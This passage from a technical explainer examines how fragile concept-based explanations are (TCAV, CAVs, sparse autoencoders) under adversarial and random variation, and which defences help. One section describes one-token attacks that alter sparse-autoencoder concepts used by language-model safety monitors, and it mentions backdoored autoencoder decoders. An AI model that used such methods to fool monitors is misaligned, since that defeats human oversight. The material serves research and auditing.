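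The first term is the activation of neuron $i$. In the second term, $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. This term is large when the activations that drive the neuron also point along the CAV. If the attack has changed the CAV's direction, the search moves towards the wrong kind of image. In the published examples, visualisations steered towards stripes or dots looked like those patterns before the attack but not after it.

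Brown and Kvinge measured the change with a version of the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares two sets of images by how another network represents them. A larger distance means the two sets look less alike.

| Visualisations compared | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two runs with different unaltered striped pictures | 0.26 |
| Attacked pictures against each unaltered run | 1.39 and 1.34 |
| Pictures with Gaussian noise against each unaltered run | 1.21 and 1.14 |
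| Attacked pictures against pictures with Gaussian noise | 0.36 |

The attack clearly changed the visualisations more than choosing new striped pictures did, but Gaussian noise changed them almost as much. The attacked and noisy visualisations were nearly as close to each other as those from two clean runs. These distances show that the method is fragile, but they give little evidence that breaking it requires an adversary. Brown and Kvinge conclude that even ordinary differences between the concept examples and the network's training images could affect such methods.

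### What could protect the examples?

A picture of a CAV does not reliably show whether it represents the intended concept. Kim and colleagues proposed making this check with DeepDream, which generates a pattern that fits the CAV. When Brown and Kvinge tried it after an attack aimed at the layer mixed4d, the patterns at two other layers still looked striped, honeycombed or scaly, apart from some unnatural colours. For stripes and zebras, an attack aimed at mixed4d lowered the scores at those two layers from 0.90 to 0.30 and from 0.68 to 0.18. A CAV can therefore keep enough of its original direction to produce a convincing picture and still give a very different score.

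An auditor could test the CAV more directly by photographing some striped and plain objects and checking whether the striped ones' activations align more closely with it. Kim and colleagues also sort images by this alignment. If the striped objects don't rank higher, the concept examples are unsuitable, whether or not someone tampered with them. Brown and Kvinge did not try this test, and the DeepDream result suggests that some attacked CAVs might pass it.

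In *GCAV* (2025), He, Sinha and colleagues propose a defence that combines the CAVs from many layers. Their method compresses each layer's CAV to the same length, trains a network to align the compressed CAVs for the same concept, and merges them into one vector. It then converts this vector back into a direction for each layer and calculates the TCAV score as usual. They report that the combined vector is less sensitive to adversarial perturbations than ordinary CAVs.

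Combining layers should help most when an attack affects only one of them. In the zebra experiment, token pushing affected every layer, whichever one it targeted, so all the CAVs in the combined vector may be wrong. He and colleagues also train the merging step to reduce the differences between the layers' TCAV scores. Agreement between layers is therefore partly a result of the training and cannot show that the concept examples are sound.

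Ordinary file security may be more useful than a new explainer. If the publisher of an image collection includes a checksum (a short code calculated from the files), users can recalculate it to detect any later change. A record of where each picture came from would help trace changes made before publication, which a checksum cannot reveal. Brown and Kvinge call for better security around explanation methods but did not test either measure. Auditors can also avoid shared collections, since 30 pictures were enough for some of Kim and colleagues' concepts. Taking the photographs themselves is safest, because an attacker could place altered pictures where a search engine will find them.

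Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images so that small changes affect it less, might also make it harder to change TCAV's results by altering the concept examples. Brown and Kvinge's study and the one by He and colleagues both used standard pretrained networks, so neither shows how much this would help. An outside auditor could not use adversarial training, because retraining would produce a different model from the one being audited.

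Brown and Kvinge tested only two explanation methods and only image classifiers, although TCAV also works on other kinds of data. They did not study visualisations that average over many images, or attacks on the non-concept examples.

### Concepts read from a language model

Researchers who study language models often use a sparse autoencoder to find concepts, which removes the need to collect examples of each one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero:

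$$z=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\phi$ sets most entries to zero, and training adjusts the weights $W$ and $b$ so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$. Each entry of $z$, called a latent, is then labeled based on the texts that activate it. A safety monitor could use these labels to check whether a model is processing a harmful request.

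In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Srinivas and colleagues tested whether changing one token (a word or part of a word) in a text could change these concepts. This attack resembles XAIFooler more than token pushing, because it alters the text under study and not the autoencoder. They attacked Meta's Llama3-8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma2, all open language models.

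The attack is an adapted form of greedy coordinate gradient, a method for finding text that makes language models produce harmful answers. It needs the weights of the language model and the autoencoder. For each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. It uses the gradient to find 300 promising replacement tokens.
2. It tries a random batch of up to 200 of them and measures how the active latents change.
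3. It keeps the best replacement and repeats the search, 10 times if the aim is only to change the concepts and up to 30 times if the aim is to imitate another text.

Li and colleagues compared texts by their concept overlap, the share of the $k$ most active latents that two texts have in common. They chose pairs of unrelated texts that mostly started with an overlap below 30%. After the untargeted attack, an altered text's overlap with its own original was about 20% to 30%. By this measure, changing one token could make a text as different from its original as an unrelated text. These figures are averages over every token position, so an attacker who chose the best position could reduce the overlap further.

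The targeted attack nearly doubled the overlap with an unrelated text. In one request for advice on insider trading, replacing "commit" with "Ethereum" raised the overlap with a question about analogue watches from 28.7% to 57.9%. Li and colleagues could also switch on or off more than 60% of the individual latents they selected, including about 90% of those they tried to turn off. They could not turn on the latents with the lowest activation for a text, probably because many of these never activate.

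As with TCAV, some of this fragility appears without an adversary. Li and colleagues had another language model make 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The leading concepts for the variants overlapped with those for the original by 66% to 73% on average, depending on the model and autoencoder. A harmless edit thus changed about 30% of the leading concepts, while the attack changed 70% to 80%. Synonyms never switched any of the selected individual latents on or off, so the attack's effect on those latents is much harder to explain as ordinary variation.

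Some of the changes in the list of concepts may be correct, because an accurate list should change somewhat when the text does. The attack does not have to preserve a text's meaning, and many of its replacements are strange. One changed "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August", which describes something else. Others inserted names from computer code.

To check whether the language model still represented the general subject, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on its activations. Each probe detected one broad concept, such as whether a request was harmful or a headline was about business. After the attack, the probes missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before, and in several tests the miss rate did not change. The subject was therefore still easy to detect in the activations when most of the leading latents had changed.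 The activations themselves must also have changed, because the autoencoder calculates its latents from them alone.

The overlap measure also makes small changes look large. If a latent counts as active only above 0.5, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 removes it from the list, just as a fall from 5 to 0 would. This effect cannot explain the most striking individual cases, though. For example, replacing "bounce" with "estate" in the headline "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" moved one latent from 9,715th place to 9th.

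The clearest errors involve latents with well-established labels. One activates on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Li and colleagues stopped it from activating on "hurled" by changing an earlier phrase from "several times" to "Mesozoic times", which did not change the meaning of "hurled".

These results are a reason for caution about using sparse autoencoders alone to monitor a model. The linear probes, which work much like CAVs, were more stable in this experiment, but the attack was not designed to fool them. An attacker who knew that a monitor used a probe could target the probe directly. The attacks also transferred between language models, though with weaker effects, so keeping a model's weights secret would not provide complete protection.

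In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) try to make the latents themselves more reliable by replacing random tokens during training, so that the autoencoder depends less on words that often occur together. This reduced one common fault, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover, and improved results on unfamiliar data. Those gains do not show how well the latents would withstand a search for the most damaging token. Li and colleagues suggest using their attack to identify unreliable latents, which a monitor could then ignore.

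The autoencoder can also be a single point of failure, because many people may download the same one and use it on every text they study. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly altered the autoencoder's inputs, and considers an attacker who tampers with its decoder before users receive it. Checksums and records of origin therefore matter as much for these files as for a shared set of striped pictures.

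## How far does a concept score depend on the random examples it is compared with?

A concept score depends on both the collection the random examples come from and which examples are drawn from it. A new draw from the same collection changes the CAV a little, and less so with larger sets. Switching to a different collection may turn the CAV in a very different direction, which larger sets do not correct. Token pushing alters the concept examples, which users normally choose with some care. The random examples can influence the CAV just as much, but they often come from whatever photographs are available.

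### The average and spread of a CAV

The two effects are easiest to separate for the difference-of-means CAV from the token-pushing example. Schnoor and colleagues treat this vector, $v$, as random because it depends on which pictures the user happens to draw. Its expectation and covariance are

$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu_C-\mu_R,\qquad \operatorname{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_C}{n}+\frac{\Sigma_R}{N}.$$

Here $\mu_C$ is the average activation over all the concept pictures the user could have sampled, and $\mu_R$ is the same average for non-concept pictures. The user samples $n$ concept pictures and $N$ non-concept pictures. The covariance matrices $\Sigma_C$ and $\Sigma_R$ describe how much each neuron's activation varies within each group and how the activations of different neurons vary together.

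The covariance shrinks as the sets grow, but the expectation does not depend on their size. More pictures therefore give a more precise estimate of $\mu_C-\mu_R$, even if $\mu_R$ comes from an unsuitable collection.

Suppose each neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 1 among both the concept pictures and the random ones. With 50 of each, every entry of the CAV has a variance of $1/50+1/50=0.04$, or a standard error of 0.20. Using 500 random pictures lowers the standard error only to about 0.15, because the 50 concept pictures still contribute 0.02 to the variance. If the user keeps the same concept pictures and redraws only the random ones, only the random pictures contribute to the variation between runs, and the standard error falls from 0.14 with 50 random pictures to 0.045 with 500.

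### What more random examples can stabilise

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that, when the concept examples stay the same, a CAV's variance falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. This holds even when the user finds the CAV by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. The proof assumes that the random examples surround the average concept example in every direction, and that the CAV settles on a limiting direction as $N$ grows. That direction depends on the collection from which the random examples come.

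They tested the prediction with 10 to 300 random examples, calculating 50 CAVs for each number and repeating the procedure ten times. The models included several image classifiers, a network that predicts income from census data, two text models, and two models that handle both images and text. The variance of the CAVs fell approximately as $1/N$ in every model.

In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew, at least after an initial fall. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero, because TCAV counts only the sign of the sensitivity.

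Suppose a zebra photograph has a true sensitivity of 0.01, and the standard error is 0.1 with 50 random pictures. A single run then gives the wrong sign 46% of the time. With 300 random pictures the error rate is still 40%, and reducing it to 2% would take 20,000. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the sign stays random however many random pictures are used. Testing more zebra photographs may not help, because they all share one CAV and many of their sensitivities can change sign together.

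Averaging the TCAV score over several independent runs is more effective. If the score from one run has a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random examples among several runs for a stable TCAV score. For a stable CAV, such as one used to steer a model's behaviour, they recommend putting as many examples as possible into one run and subtracting averages. They add that the right numbers vary between networks, layers and software settings.

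Repeated small runs can nevertheless give a different average score from larger ones. A photograph whose sensitivity is one standard error above zero counts towards the score in 84% of runs, but in 98% if each run uses four times as many random examples. The average score therefore depends on the size of each run as well as the number of runs, and a user should report both.

Martin (2019), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, measured how much the TCAV score for stripes and zebras varied in Inception v3, an image classifier. He compared striped pictures with ten different sets of random pictures, and for each set he varied which striped and random pictures he trained on. The table gives the average score and its standard deviation in two layers, mixed6 and the later mixed9.

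| How Martin calculated the CAV | mixed6 | mixed9 |
|---|---|---|
| One support vector machine, sets of 50 random pictures | 0.83 ± 0.054 | 0.48 ± 0.284 |
| Average of 100 support vector machines, sets of 50 | 0.85 ± 0.021 | 0.45 ± 0.166 |
| Difference of means, sets of 50 | 0.87 ± 0.012 | 0.56 ± 0.085 |
| Difference of means, sets of 500 | 0.87 ± 0.010 | 0.56 ± 0.042 |

The original TCAV software uses a support vector machine, which depends mainly on the pictures closest to the boundary between the groups, so a few unusual pictures can change the CAV's direction considerably. The training process is also partly random. In mixed9, the range within one standard deviation of the average score was about 0.20 to 0.76. Someone who tried several random sets and reported only one could have presented stripes as either important or unimportant.

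The difference of means was much more stable. Increasing the random sets from 50 to 500 pictures halved its standard deviation in mixed9, although it would have fallen to about a third if the variance had scaled as $1/N$. Some of the remaining variation may come from the changing selection of striped pictures, and adding random pictures would not reduce that part.

Martin also suggests counting only sensitivities above a threshold, set two standard deviations above the average for CAVs trained on random pictures alone. In a later layer, images of pure noise had the same ordinary TCAV score for stripes as zebra photographs. A threshold of 0.05 removed almost all the noise images from the count and none of the zebras. This makes a high score more meaningful, but photographs close to the threshold can still move in and out of the count.

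### How another comparison can reverse the result

Suppose the concept pictures in a layer with two neurons have an average activation of $(2,0)$, and the gradient of the zebra score is $(1,-2)$ for every zebra photograph. The network and the concept pictures stay the same, but the user compares them with different collections:

| Average activation of non-concept pictures | CAV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
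| $(0,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | 2 |
| $(0,-1)$ | $(2,1)$ | 0 |
| $(0,-3)$ | $(2,3)$ | −4 |

With the first collection, the TCAV score is 1, so the concept appears to support the class in every photograph. With the last collection, the score is 0. TCAV scales each CAV to length 1, which changes the sensitivities to 1, 0 and about −1.1 but keeps their signs the same.

The second neuron might respond to brightness. If the non-concept pictures are unusually dark, the CAV for stripes also points towards brighter pictures. This network lowers its zebra score for brighter pictures, and that effect outweighs the effect of the stripes. The calculation is correct for these two sets of pictures, but the user would be wrong to attribute the whole result to stripes. SHAP's background data create a similar problem by changing what an input is compared with.

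Chance is unlikely to cause so large a shift. If the second neuron has a standard deviation of 1 across random pictures, the average of 50 pictures has a standard error of 0.14, so an average of −1, where the sensitivity reaches zero, would be seven standard errors from the true average of 0. Deliberate selection could easily produce that average. If the activations follow a normal distribution, drawing only from the 38% of pictures with the lowest values would give an average of about −1. Choosing the lowest 50 out of 10,000 would bring the average to about −2.9, which nearly reproduces the last row.

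An analyst can bias a CAV unintentionally through the choice of random examples. If the analyst compared close-up pictures of striped fabric with outdoor photographs, the CAV would also capture the difference between close-ups and landscapes. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a 2023 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which CAVs for the same concept, learned from different image collections, sometimes pointed in quite different directions.

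The problem also affects tables. For the income model, Wenkmann and Garreau defined the concept "female" using women's records and compared these with random records. Women in a census sample may also differ from other people in average working hours or occupation, and the CAV would include those differences. To isolate the role of recorded sex, an auditor could compare each woman's record with a copy that differs only in that entry. Any difference between the averages of the two sets would then come from how the network uses the sex column.

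### What the attack on a CIFAR-10 network establishes

Schnoor and colleagues warn that the choice of non-concept examples is rather arbitrary and that a CAV can depend on it strongly. They illustrate the danger with an attack on ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each class $k$, the attacker chooses a sign $s_k$, either $+1$ or $-1$, that the class's sensitivities should avoid. The attacker then looks for a vector $w$ that makes the following count as small as possible:

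$$\sum_k\sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl\{s_k\,\bigl(X^{(k)}w\bigr)_i>0\bigr\}.$$

Each row of $X^{(k)}$ belongs to one input of class $k$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when that input has the unwanted sign and 0 otherwise. Schnoor and colleagues describe the rows as activations, although a sensitivity is the product of the CAV and a gradient. A count changes in jumps, so they replace it with a smooth approximation that an optimiser can use. They show how the sensitivities of three classes change under two choices of signs.

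The attack manipulates the vector in the layer's activation space. The paper does not describe non-concept pictures that would produce this vector, so it does not show that someone could carry out the attack by supplying pictures. Schnoor and colleagues present the attack as a worst case and leave a general study of robustness to future work.

Without such a limit, finding a suitable vector can be easy. If a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, and the inputs' gradients are linearly independent, some vector gives every input whichever sign the attacker wants. The harder question is whether real pictures could produce it. For a CAV calculated from averages, the non-concept pictures would need an average activation of

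$$\mu_R=\mu_C-t\,w,$$

where $t$ can be any positive number. An attacker could search a large collection for pictures with roughly this average, or alter ordinary photographs as in token pushing. A small $t$ would require less movement away from the concept pictures, but the two averages would then be so close that chance differences could turn the CAV. An experiment that built such a set, checked that its pictures looked ordinary and recalculated the TCAV score would be much stronger evidence.

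### What the significance test can and cannot catch

To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues typically repeat the analysis with 500 batches of random examples. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5:

$$t=\frac{\bar T-0.5}{s_T/\sqrt{500}}.$$

Here $\bar T$ is the average TCAV score and $s_T$ is the standard deviation between runs. The reference value is 0.5 because a CAV between two random sets is equally likely to point either way. Swapping the sets reverses the CAV and turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2, so the scores should average 0.5.

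Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter when an analyst tests several hypotheses. They halve the usual p-value limit from 0.05 to 0.025. This correction is too weak for a wide search. If an analyst tested 20 irrelevant concepts in each of ten layers, about five of the 200 tests would still pass by chance.

The test is good at rejecting a CAV whose direction depends mainly on the latest random draw, because that CAV's scores will fall on both sides of 0.5. However, with 500 runs the test also detects very small effects. An average score of 0.53 would pass even with a standard deviation as large as Martin's 0.284, so a statistically significant concept may not be important.

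The method of calculating the CAV can also change the test result. If Martin's averages and standard deviations for mixed9 held over 500 independent runs, stripes would fail the test with single support vector machines, have a significant negative effect on zebras with averaged machines (average score 0.45), and have a significant positive effect with the difference of means (0.56). Martin used only ten random sets, so the true averages may be closer together, but the example shows how much the result can depend on small differences around 0.5.

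A meaningless concept can pass too, because the concept pictures stay the same in every run. Suppose an analyst presents 50 random pictures as a concept. By chance, their average activation will differ somewhat from that of other pictures, and this difference will be present in every run. If it raises a class's sensitivity by one standard error, and all the photographs in the class have the same gradient, the average score will be about 0.84 and the concept would easily pass.

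The analyst can check whether the CAV distinguishes new concept pictures from new random ones. Martin's classifiers learned nothing meaningful when trained to separate two sets of random pictures, so this check should detect an arbitrary concept.

Neither check detects a biased collection of non-concept pictures. In the two-neuron example, if both neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and each run uses 50 non-concept pictures from a collection centred on $(0,-3)$, the sensitivity is −4 with a standard error of about 0.32. Practically all 500 runs would therefore give a score of 0, and the analyst would conclude that the concept consistently counts against the class.

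The bias also makes the CAV look more reliable. If both groups have the same spread, a classifier based on the two averages correctly classifies 84% of new pictures when the non-concept average is $(0,0)$, and 96% when it is $(0,-3)$. The groups are easier to separate in the second case because they differ in brightness as well as stripes. An analyst who treats high accuracy as evidence that the network has learned the concept would prefer the biased comparison.

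### Better ways to calculate the vector

*Adversarial TCAV* proposes A-CAV to make the CAV more reliable. A-CAV makes small adversarial changes to each concept and non-concept input to increase the network's confidence in the class it already predicts. This should move the two groups' activations further apart. A-CAV then trains a linear classifier ten times with different random examples and averages the resulting vectors.

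The researchers tested A-CAV by searching for images that contain a concept. They trained CAVs for fins, sorted test images by their sensitivity to that concept and measured recall, the share of shark images that the method found. With VGG16, an image classifier, average recall over 50 random seeds rose from 18.35% with ordinary TCAV to 76.83% with A-CAV, and the standard deviation fell from 11.08 to 3.44 percentage points. Recall rose less for ResNet-18, from 43.89% to 62.34%, and for AlexNet, from 36.87% to 64.72%.

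These results show that A-CAV finds the right images more consistently, but recall does not measure whether a TCAV score is correct. The network probably classifies pictures of fins as sharks, so increasing its confidence may turn the CAV towards sharks in general, which would improve recall without isolating fins. The experiment also combines the adversarial changes with averaging, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

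The paper's adversarial test altered the test images but not the non-concept examples. As the changes grew, the images moved away from the A-CAV more slowly than from an ordinary CAV. Averaging could not correct a biased selection of non-concept examples, because every vector in the average would have the same bias.

PatternCAV, by Pahde and colleagues, addresses a different weakness of classifiers. Suppose one neuron responds to stripes plus some background noise, and another responds only to the noise. A classifier can separate striped pictures more accurately by subtracting the second neuron from the first, so the CAV includes a neuron unrelated to stripes. PatternCAV instead uses the direction in which activations change with the concept. Schnoor and colleagues show that, for two groups of pictures, this direction is the difference between their mean activations.

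Noise that has the same average in both groups therefore does not affect PatternCAV, but a difference in brightness between the groups does, because the difference of means includes it. The vectors in the two-neuron example are PatternCAVs, and one of them gave a sensitivity of −4. The attack by Schnoor and colleagues manipulates a vector directly, so it does not test how well PatternCAV resists a chosen set of pictures.

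*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) calculates the vector from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept pictures. This vector points in the same direction as the PatternCAV vector, even with unequal numbers of concept and random pictures, so the two methods give identical TCAV scores when they use the same pictures. With equal numbers, the FastCAV vector is exactly half as long.

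Schmalwasser and colleagues calculated CAVs from 60 concept pictures and 60 random ones, repeating the calculation with 30 random sets. They measured agreement between the CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For Inception v3, the average similarity was 0.795 (an angle of about 37 degrees) with FastCAV and 0.338 (about 70 degrees) with a support vector machine. FastCAV was also about 46 times as fast on average, which makes it more practical to repeat an analysis with many random sets.

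They recommend at least 60 examples per concept because the CAVs' accuracy remained high above that number. A user who needs a stable direction may want more random pictures. If these are the only source of variation, the similarity between two CAVs is approximately

$$\frac{a}{a+b/N},$$

where $a$ is the squared length of the expected CAV and $b$ is the total variance of the random pictures' activations. A similarity of 0.795 with 60 random pictures would then rise to about 0.94 with 240, which reduces the typical angle to 20 degrees. This is only a rough estimate because the published figure averages over many concepts and layers.

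FastCAV and the support vector machine produced similar vectors, with an average similarity of 0.898 for Inception v3. They also led to similar conclusions about which patterns matter when a network recognises ladybirds. This agreement is useful evidence that the shortcut works, but it would not reveal bias in the non-concept pictures, because both methods would use them. Schmalwasser and colleagues drew these pictures at random, so their comparisons measure ordinary variation, not resistance to an adversary.

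### Naming and choosing the comparison

Relative TCAV compares a concept with other chosen concepts instead of random examples. For stripes, Kim and colleagues suggest a combined set of dotted and meshed textures, so the score describes the effect of stripes as opposed to dots and meshes. This is easier to interpret than a comparison with random pictures, and it suits related concepts whose ordinary CAVs overlap.

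Relative TCAV does not prevent the analyst from choosing a convenient comparison concept. Two relative CAVs for stripes can give different but correct results if one compares stripes with dots and the other compares them with plain fabric. Relative TCAV has also failed against token pushing, although that attack altered the striped pictures, not the comparison pictures.

Automatic methods can leave less room for deliberate selection. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses software to find the parts of images that show each concept, then subtracts the average activation for the other concepts from the average for the one under study. This removes the need to pick random photographs, but the resulting CAV still depends on which other concepts are listed. The CAV for "yellow beak" may differ depending on whether most of the other concepts are parts of birds or parts of vehicles.

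As with SHAP's background data, an auditor can prevent a biased selection by drawing the non-concept examples at random. The auditor should define the population before seeing any scores, for example as all the images the network receives in use. The report should state the population, the number of examples in each run and the number of runs. Repeating the analysis with a second reasonable population would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of population.

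If a company has published a TCAV score, the auditor can keep the company's concept pictures and replace only the non-concept ones. In the two-neuron example, the company's selected pictures would give a sensitivity of −4, while a random sample centred on $(0,0)$ would give about 2. With 50 pictures, sampling error would almost never produce such a difference. The auditor would still have to find out whether the company selected the pictures to mislead or to make a different comparison.
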